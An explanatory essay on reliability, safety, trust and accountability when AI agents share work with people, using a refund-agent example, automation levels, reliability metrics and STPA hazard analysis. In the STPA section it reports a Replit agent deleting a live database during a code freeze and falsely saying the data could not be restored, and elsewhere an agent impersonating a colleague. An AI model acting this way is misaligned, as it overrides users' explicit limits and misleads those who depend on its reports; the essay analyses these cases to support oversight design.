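# Reliability, Accountability, Trust and Safety When People and AI Share Work

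## What the four requirements mean and what it is for an AI to be autonomous

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Software teams, customer-service departments and clinics now give agents part of a job and keep the rest for people. Whoever sets up this work wants it to run dependably and without serious harm, which are usually called reliability and safety. They also want staff to rely on the agent as far as it deserves, usually called trust, and someone to answer for the result, usually called accountability. Engineers in aviation and industrial control had to think about most of these requirements long before language models existed, because they also had to decide what to give to a machine and what to leave with an operator.

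An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refund requests. At first the agent only reads the customer's message, looks up the order and drafts a reply. An employee corrects the reply, sends it and pays any refund. After some months the shop lets the agent pay refunds of up to $50, while larger claims still go to an employee. Later the agent settles every case alone, and staff see a case only if they look for it or the customer complains.

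This is close to how companies work in practice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent as an example. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, the guide advises developers to have agents pass high-risk decisions, including large refunds, to a person. Passing a case to someone with the authority to decide it is called escalation. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, describes much the same progression. At first the agent proposes and a person decides, then people check only the consequential actions, and finally the agent acts freely within set permissions. The paper reports that most companies in regulated fields don't take the last step and still require human approval for destructive actions.

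### The four requirements

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does its task, across repeated runs and changed conditions. A reliable refund agent treats the same torn jacket the same way on Monday and on Thursday, however the customer phrases the complaint. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability from accuracy and builds a set of metrics on the distinction. Suppose two agents each get one claim in ten wrong. If one fails only on orders in a foreign currency, staff can handle those orders themselves, but if the other fails at random, staff can't predict which claims it will get wrong. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, defines reliability more strictly. It requires a system to perform as required,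 without failure, for a given period and under given conditions, so an agent that is wrong in the same way every time would not qualify.

Safety means keeping harm acceptably rare and limited, including when something fails. NIST's definition covers danger to life, health, property and the environment. A refund agent mostly puts money and privacy at risk, for instance by paying $5,000 on a $50 claim or sending one customer's address to another. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, through simulated customer-service cases that included refunds. The most common rule violation was a wrong charge or a wrong refund. They define safety narrowly, as how bad the consequences are when an agent fails, and treat it as one part of reliability. But they leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

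Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, draw a similar definition from research on human teams, where trusting a partner means accepting vulnerability without fully knowing that partner's competence, intentions or future behaviour. An employee who sends the agent's draft unread is trusting it. Whether the agent deserves that trust depends on its trustworthiness, which is a property of the system rather than an attitude of the employee. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, prefers the word "trustworthy" because people trust some systems that do not deserve it. A shop should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do on each task. An employee with calibrated trust might send replies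 about late parcels unread but read every reply about damaged goods.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. Liability is narrower and means a legal duty to compensate for harm or be penalised for it. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund for a broken kettle, the shop may be liable for the price. Accountability also requires someone, perhaps the head of customer service, who can explain the refusal and whose standing suffers if it keeps happening. A shop can pay every claim it legally owes and still have nobody who can explain what went wrong. A manager also has to answer for slow or rude replies, even though they may break no law.

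*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) ties the two ideas closely together. It argues that accountability cannot pass to a system that bears no professional liability, so people should keep evaluative judgements and professional sign-off. Under its protocol, a credentialed accountant owns every documented conclusion and must be able to defend it under professional review. The argument applies only partly to the refund desk, since a customer-service employee usually has no licence to lose. But the agent there also loses nothing when it is wrong, so someone else has to bear the consequences.

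Each requirement depends on the others. Reliability depends on accountability, because faults tend to recur until someone who must answer for them has a reason to trace and fix them. Safety depends on reliability, because people can only set sensible limits on behaviour they can roughly foresee. It also depends on calibrated trust, so that someone is still watching when the agent goes wrong. Calibrated trust requires a record of reliable and safe performance, and someone who answers for failures. Chen and colleagues point out that AI systems lack the reputations and accountability structures that help people make sense of a human colleague's mistakes. Accountability requires an agent that is reliable and safe enough, and overseers who are attentive enough, for a named person to fairly answer for what the agent does.

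NIST's diagram similarly shows validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of a trustworthy system, with accountability and transparency together alongside all of them. NIST adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, but acknowledges that organisations usually have to trade some characteristics against others. These are a standards body's judgements, and NIST does not measure how strong the links are. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) arranges the parts as a sequence: transparency makes an agent's operations visible, accountability settles who is responsible, and trustworthiness turns both into a willingness to rely on the agent. The last step blurs the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. Knowing how an agent operates and who is responsible for it may well make people willing to rely on it, but the agent deserves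 that reliance only if it performs well.

### Levels and stages of automation

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person directing or approving it. The best-known way to describe it is a scale of levels from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate remotely. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were meant to counter the tendency at the time to speak of systems as either automated or not. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) set out the scale in ten steps, which apply to the refund agent as follows.

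| Level | What the computer does | The refund agent at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Settles every case, and staff have no part in it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Settles cases and reports the ones it selects |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Settles cases and answers staff queries about them |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays, then notifies an employee of each refund |
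| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Pays after ten minutes unless an employee cancels |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Prepares the payment and waits for a click |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Drafts one reply |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Offers a full refund, half, or store credit |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | Lists every remedy the shop's policy allows |
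| 1 | Offers no help | Leaves the employee to handle the case by hand |

The agent works at level 4 while it only drafts replies. Once it may pay small refunds, it works at two levels, perhaps level 7 for claims under $50 and level 5 for claims above. When it settles everything alone, it works at level 8 or 9. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person finds out afterwards. This matters for accountability because at level 9 the agent chooses which cases to report, so a wrong refund that it does not recognise as wrong goes unreported. A mistake like this, with no visible sign of failure, is called a silent error.

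The National Research Council held that the right level of automation for a task depends on uncertainty and risk. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable consequences, so a computer may do it at a high level of automation. Sending an instruction to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly, so the Council held that such tasks should stay at lower levels. For the shop, that would put a $10 refund on a lost parcel high on the scale and closing an account for suspected fraud low on it. The ten levels do not by themselves determine where a task belongs. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replies in his book that it was never meant to in the original report.

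A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the computer is doing. The National Research Council had already separated gathering information from choosing an action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the refund case, the agent collects the order, the delivery record and the customer's photographs, works out whether the claim fits the policy, decides on a refund, and pays it.

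Two shops that require an employee's approval for every payment are both at level 5 on the scale, even if the employee in one shop opens the photographs and the order while the employee in the other sees only the agent's two-line summary. If the agent overlooked a photograph, the first employee can notice, but the second almost certainly cannot.

The four stages bring the description closer to a workflow, which sets out the steps of a piece of work in order and who or what performs, checks and may stop each one. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) argues that workflows are the missing unit of analysis, and that researchers should record what agents may recommend, decide or execute and where workers review, authorise or override. The same idea underlies the claim that an organisation has to meet the four requirements through work design as well as better models.

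### Human control as a separate dimension

Shneiderman objects to putting human control and full automation at opposite ends of a single scale, because this implies that every increase in automation reduces human control. He finds the same assumption in the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. He instead puts automation and human control on separate axes, which allows for designs that are high on both.

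One of his examples is an elevator. Software coordinates the cars, opens the doors only at a floor and works alongside triply redundant safety systems, while the passenger picks the destination, watches the display and feels in charge of the trip. Firefighters can override the system. A phone camera sets its own aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand, but the user sees the picture before taking it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, the user can correct the mistake by touching the screen.

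Other tasks suit other combinations of automation and human control. An airbag has to inflate before a person could react, so it needs high automation with no human control, and therefore very thorough testing. Someone playing the piano wants full control and little automation, because they want to do the playing themselves.

Shneiderman's fullest example of the combinations of automation and control is devices that give pain medicine to hospital patients. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automated device could choose doses from body sensors and the time of day, but sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A hand-held trigger lets patients request medicine when they feel pain, but they could overdose, so such pumps lock for six to ten minutes after a dose and cap the total over one to four hours. His preferred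 design keeps the trigger, adds sensors and machine learning to adjust the dose, explains the limits to the patient, and connects hundreds of pumps to a control centre where staff watch for failures and review the records.

He also describes a region of excessive automation and places the Boeing 737 MAX in it. The aircraft's automatic flight-control software, MCAS, relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed MCAS could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots had no training in overriding it. Too much human control is also dangerous, so aircraft software blocks reverse thrust until a landing-gear gauge registers that the plane is on the ground.

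The objection is persuasive that people can control an agent without approving each action. A shop whose agent pays refunds without approval can still set the spending limit, read the reason for each payment, reverse mistakes and switch the agent off. A shop without these powers is much worse off, even if its agent has the same level of autonomy. But the levels still describe a real difference, because each refund either waits for a person's approval or does not. Shneiderman's best examples, the elevator and the camera, are also mature products that do well-understood tasks. He places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier and says the field still needs objective measures of control and autonomy. He also leaves open how people can stay vigilant and keep their skills when they seldom have to act.

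Shneiderman assigns the requirements to different parts of an organisation and to bodies outside it. Reliability comes from technical practices such as audit trails, benchmark tests and continuing checks on data. Safety comes from management, through leaders who commit to it, staff who feel invited to report problems, and boards that review failures and near misses. Trust comes from independent oversight by regulators, professional bodies, certifiers, auditors and insurers. At the shop, engineers would keep the log of every refund, managers would review the near misses each month, and an outside auditor would sample the cases.

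Accountability has no such place in the scheme. The word occurs once in the paper, in a description of the topics on IBM's design website; Shneiderman's own term is "responsibility". In his account, good technical practices support human responsibility, and that responsibility leads designers to add audit trails and clear feedback. He also rejects the idea that computers are teammates, which leaves only people to bear responsibility. He does not work out which of them should explain a wrong refund to the customer, or what should happen to that person if the explanation is poor. He writes that practical guidelines for responsibility are beyond the paper.

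## Measuring how reliable an AI agent is

A shop that knows its AI agent's average success rate can estimate how many refunds the agent will get wrong next month, but not which ones, or whether a customer who asked again would get a different answer. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, still report one average from a single run through a fixed set of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measure three things that the average leaves out. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, robustness is whether it still works when the wording or tools change, and predictability is whether its confidence helps predict its failures.

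### Consistency

Suppose two agents work through the same large set of refund requests and both get 80% right. Agent A always solves the same 80% of the requests and always fails the rest, while Agent B solves every request 80% of the time. Testing each agent once per request would not reveal this difference.

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each of T tasks several times and notes p, the share of runs that succeed on that task. The score is an average over all the tasks:

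Outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by that peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. Agent A scores 1 overall, while agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Because an agent that fails every task also scores 1, the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

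| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of five successes in five tries at a random task | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of at least one success in five tries | 80% | 99.97% |

Researchers report versions of both bottom rows. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k makes B look nearly perfect. That is fair when a programmer can test five attempts and keep the one that works, but not when a customer gets only one refund decision.

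Staff can learn which cases A gets wrong and escalate them, but B's failures follow no pattern, so staff must either check everything or accept that one case in five is wrong. However, B can be improved by repetition. If its errors are independent, taking the majority answer from five tries raises its success rate from 80% to 94%, whereas A would make the same mistake five times. The shop could use this method to decide whether a claim fits its policy, as long as it pays the refund only once.

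Real agents are a mixture of A and B. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

An agent can also reach the same result by different routes and at different costs. Rabanser and colleagues compare routes in two ways: how often each type of action occurs, and how many edits it would take to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. An agent that edits the code first on one run and writes the tests first on the next is harder to audit, even if both runs succeed. To illustrate how much costs can vary, they describe a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that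 providers charge for) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. More consistency isn't always better, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use.

### Robustness

A robust agent does about as well when conditions change as it did before. The metric is a simple ratio:

Robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1

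If the refund agent solves 80% of requests in their original wording and 60% after a rewording, it scores 0.75, the ratio of the two. Rabanser and colleagues compute this ratio for three kinds of change. They rephrase the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". They change the format of the data and tools, for instance by renaming a field or writing a date differently. They also make tools fail with timeouts and server errors. A good agent retries or finds another source instead of treating a timeout as proof that the order does not exist.

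### Predictability

An agent that can identify the tasks it is likely to get wrong can pass them to a person. To test for this ability, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each task how confident it is. They express its answer as a number c between 0 and 1 and compare it with the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Calibration is whether the stated confidence matches the success rate on average. The tester sorts the tasks into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

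Calibration error = Σ (tasks in group ÷ all tasks) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and random confidence would score 0.5 on average.

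The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which Rabanser and colleagues subtract from 1 so that higher is better:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its true chance of success, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

Take an agent that solves 80 tasks out of 100, and compare two ways it might report its confidence.

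| | Reports 80% every time | Reports 95% when right and 30% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (1 minus the error) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The agent that always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the 20 failures. The other agent's percentages are slightly off, but the shop could catch every one of its mistakes by sending every case below 50% confidence to an employee. That agent rightly gets the better Brier score.

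Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score alone for predictability in their overall reliability score. This metric isn't quite independent of raw accuracy, although they describe their metrics that way. An agent that reported its average accuracy as its confidence on every task would score 0.84 at 80% accuracy and 0.95 at 95% accuracy, without getting any better at flagging its mistakes. Some of the progress on predictability may therefore be progress on accuracy, which is a good reason to look at discrimination separately.

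### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline and checks whether the agent leaves the booking database in the correct state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

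Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team set its "temperature" (which controls how randomly it chooses words) to zero. Another model wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In further runs, the test software disrupted tool calls with a probability of 20%, or changed the names and formats of the data.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and narrow choices make steady behaviour easier than it is on the open web.

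Calibration improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, although agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, though from a low base, and stagnated or got worse on GAIA. For most models on τ-bench, sending the least confident cases to a person would have worked no better than sending cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. So an escalation rule that relies on the agent's own confidence could easily fail, even if the agent's average confidence looks about right.

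Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt the same task. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, though they gained less in reliability than in accuracy.

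Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed. But the tool-failure test was gentler than its 20% disruption rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a disrupted call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees an error. The agent therefore sees an error in only about one in ten disrupted calls, or roughly 2% of all calls. Models had more trouble with reworded tasks. Most of the leading models coped with rewording on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to start an entirely different search.

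I would not put much weight on small differences between models here.

The set has only 26 tasks, so a single task moves the success rate by almost four percentage points. Running each task only five times also makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0 for outcome consistency but would average 0.2, because five runs can never split evenly, and agent B would average 0.49 instead of 0.36. The zero temperature probably raises the consistency scores too. Rabanser and colleagues add that they tried only one agent setup per benchmark and that other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics or weights. The low consistency scores are still mostly credible, since two of these problems push the scores up.

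A shop would also need to know whether such results apply to its own refund desk. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under them. If the shop changes the prompt, the model or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects. Rabanser and colleagues agree that the field should eventually meet this standard, but think it is too early to apply it to agents in general, which may encounter any web page or instruction and can reach a correct result by unacceptable means. The refund desk is an easier case because the shop knows its policy, its tools and roughly what customers ask for, so it could write down what counts as a failure and test for it.

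### Guessing

An AI agent can decline a question it can't answer, or it can guess. Its guessing rate is the number of wrong answers it gives divided by the number of questions it either answers wrongly or declines. A higher guessing rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. If one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 60%, while another answers 40 correctly and has a guessing rate of 10%, each gives six wrong answers. A person can take over the 54 questions the second model declines, but a wrong guess looks just like a correct answer. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. A benchmark that scores only correct answers gives no credit for this, so it rewards guessing.

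### How errors add up over many steps

A refund takes a handful of steps, but a programming task can take hundreds. If a task succeeds only when every step does, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task (0.99^100). To finish 80% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can never recover from one, neither of which is quite true. Agents succeed more often than the formula predicts when they notice a failed test and fix the code, or when the error is in a step that doesn't affect the result. They also succeed more often if their errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, because more of the other tasks then have no errors.

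AI agents do worse when one mistake makes the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues traced how errors spread through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the median run, the original error occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the final failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the underlying error. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault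 lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed. An AI model annotated the runs, reading each one once. Still, the agents often already had the evidence they needed, which is a reason to doubt that longer runs automatically give agents more chances to recover.

Using more agents does not necessarily improve reliability. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so engineers cannot multiply the agents' individual failure rates to find how often all of them will fail. Two agents that each miss 10% of errors would both miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same errors.

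### How long a task an agent can complete

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and has an agent try each task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people.

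In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had been doubling about every 131 days for models since 2023. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports 50% horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's task set had few tasks the model could not do. METR (2026) also found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, reports that capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

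An agent that fails half the time would be a poor choice for unsupervised work, so horizons at higher success rates matter more for reliability than the 50% horizon. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which the commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. That is plausible, but a shop that wants 99% of its refunds to be right can't tell from METR's published horizons whether an agent is reliable enough.

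Agents complete much shorter tasks in everyday work at AI companies. *Research acceleration*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also differed widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring a model's training and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

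Part of the gap comes from how the two sources count human time. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a colleague's request may have neither. The in-house figures are probably the better guide for a company deciding what to hand over to an AI agent, since its own work is likely to be messy too. The in-house figures are also rising quickly, as the OpenAI figures show.

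### Whether better models make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability still needs to be measured even if models keep improving this fast. They accept that a model that is always right would also be perfectly consistent, and that complete confidence in its answers would always be justified, but they consider this case irrelevant in practice. Current models still make mistakes on realistic tasks, and two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

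The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Agent B spreads its failures evenly over all the tasks, which makes it the least consistent agent possible at any given accuracy. Its outcome consistency would be 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The lowest possible consistency therefore rises with accuracy, at least on the tasks in the test, although an agent like B at 95% is still less consistent than agent A at 80%. Harder benchmarks don't change this for a shop whose refund requests stay much the same from year to year.

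But even at 99% accuracy, a shop that handles 10,000 claims a month gets 100 of them wrong, and it matters a great deal whether staff can tell which ones to check. High accuracy on one set of requests also doesn't guarantee that the agent will handle new wording or a changed database. And companies tend to give better agents harder work. Better models may solve most of the reliability problems for a shop that keeps its agent on small refunds. If the shop adds disputed claims and suspected fraud as soon as the agent seems good enough, it will keep giving the agent tasks that it only sometimes gets right.

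## Why a reliable system can still be unsafe

A refund agent could score well on consistency, robustness and predictability and still cost the shop a lot of money. Suppose its instructions are to refund a customer as soon as the order record reads "returned", and the warehouse software is designed to write "returned" as soon as the customer prints a return label. Both programs would be working as intended, but the shop would refund people who never send anything back. More test runs would only confirm that the agent is consistent.

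Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, defines reliability in *Engineering a Safer World* much as NIST does, as the probability that something meets its specified requirements. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. She concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because safety is a property of the whole system, not of its individual parts.

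### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut off its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced brief false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was normal and expected, but nobody included it in the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) adds that the lander was still 40 metres up. The software was running then only because its engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The legs and the software both did what their specifications required.

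Leveson finds the same pattern in organisations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The first officer had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the timetable, as officers commonly did. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. The designers had left the car deck undivided so that vehicles could drive on and off easily, but this also let the water run to one side. Each decision made sense to the people who took it. The example is less clear-cut than that of the lander, because the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. But a sister ship had once crossed safely with its doors open, so that lapse alone does not explain the disaster.

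An unreliable part can also be harmless. Operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that does not suit the circumstances, and engineers design some equipment to stop in a safe state when it breaks. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) gives a medical example from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged that a language model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. Yet a later trial there with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that its investigators linked to the model. The trial does not rule out rarer or slower harm. The model's good advice may also have offset some of the bad, since it fully removed an existing risk in 118 of the 1,469 encounters. Correct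 advice can hurt patients too, for instance by sending specialists more patients than they have time to see.

Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so each burst does more damage. A refund agent that stops whenever a customer's address looks odd settles fewer claims, but sends less money to fraudsters.

The lander's software was badly specified, and a complete specification would count the crash as a failure. Rabanser and colleagues come close to this view when they treat safety as one part of reliability. Reliability does matter for safety wherever a part's failure is itself dangerous, as with a car's brakes. But testers can only check an agent against requirements that somebody has written down, so a higher pass rate doesn't show whether the agent meets requirements that everyone forgot.

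### Hazard analysis and the Replit deletion

Leveson's method for finding forgotten requirements is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It treats a system as a set of controllers, which may be programs, people or whole organisations. Each controller gives commands to something and receives feedback about it. The analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous, whereas older methods estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. An incident from July 2025 shows how the method works.

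Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from Replit and had told it to make no more changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. By SaaStr's own account, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. He had also not realised that Replit kept test and live data in a single database.

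An analyst using STPA first names the losses, meaning anything the people involved value and are not willing to lose. Here the main loss would be the company's records. The analyst then names the hazard, a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here the hazard is that development work erases or alters live records, and the worst case is that nobody has a usable backup. At Replit the hazard occurred, but a backup existed and Lemkin got the records back.

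Reversing the hazard gives a constraint to prevent it: development work must not change live records. Leveson and Thomas also recommend a constraint for when prevention fails. If records disappear, someone must notice and be able to restore them.

The analyst then maps who sends commands to what, and what information comes back. Lemkin typed instructions to the agent, the agent sent commands to the database and read the results, and Lemkin relied largely on the agent's reports. The analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe.

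| How a command can be unsafe | Example for an agent that manages a database |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when needed | Makes no backup before a risky change |
| The agent gives it when it should not | Deletes records in the live database |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Deletes the old records before copying them |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Ends a restoration halfway through |

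Lemkin's agent made the second mistake. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a similar checklist to machine-learning systems and reports that language models are effective at working through it systematically.

The last step is to ask why a controller might give the unsafe command. Often the controller has wrong information about the situation. Thomas (2024) traces the lander's crash from a false signal to a false record of touchdown to the command that cut the engines. Something similar may have happened at Replit, since SaaStr reports that the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. The agent said it had "panicked", but that is weak evidence of the cause. Lemkin also had wrong information, first about the shared database and then about the chance of recovery. His freeze existed only as an instruction in the chat, and according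 to SaaStr, Replit's design offered no way to enforce it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate databases for development and live data, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separate databases enforce the constraint on development work, and the restoration tools help when prevention fails. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze.

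Lemkin's agent disobeyed clear instructions, so it was unreliable as well as unsafe. A more obedient agent would probably not have deleted anything that day. But if Lemkin had asked a perfectly obedient agent to delete the test data, it could have wiped the live records too, because both were in the same database. Separating the databases removes that danger however well the agent follows instructions.

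Leveson and Thomas report that STPA, their own method, found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. But STPA considers worst cases without estimating how likely they are, so a shop with a small budget can use it to rank hazards by the size of the loss but not by how often to expect it. It is also much harder to identify the right hazard before an accident than after one.

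### Scoring an agent's safety

A shop that wants to compare two agents needs some estimate of how often each one does harm and how serious the harm is. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the two:

Safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation)

A violation is a breach of a rule the testers set in advance, such as a ban on revealing personal data. An AI model reads the record of each task and rates any violation as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a task contains several violations, only the worst one counts.

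Two very different agents can get the same score. The table's costs, $10 for a minor violation and $10,000 for a severe one, are invented for illustration.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 4% | 1% |
| Severity of each violation | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Violations in 10,000 claims | 400 minor | 100 severe |
| Total cost | $4,000 | $1,000,000 |

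The formula counts a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, when it may be a thousand times as bad. It helps to look at the frequency and severity of violations separately. Agent D breaks the rules less often, but each of its violations has the maximum severity. Rabanser and colleagues publish both measures as well as the combined score.

They leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that an average does not hide rare catastrophes, and they consider any decline in safety separately. But the safety score is also an average, so it can hide these catastrophes too.

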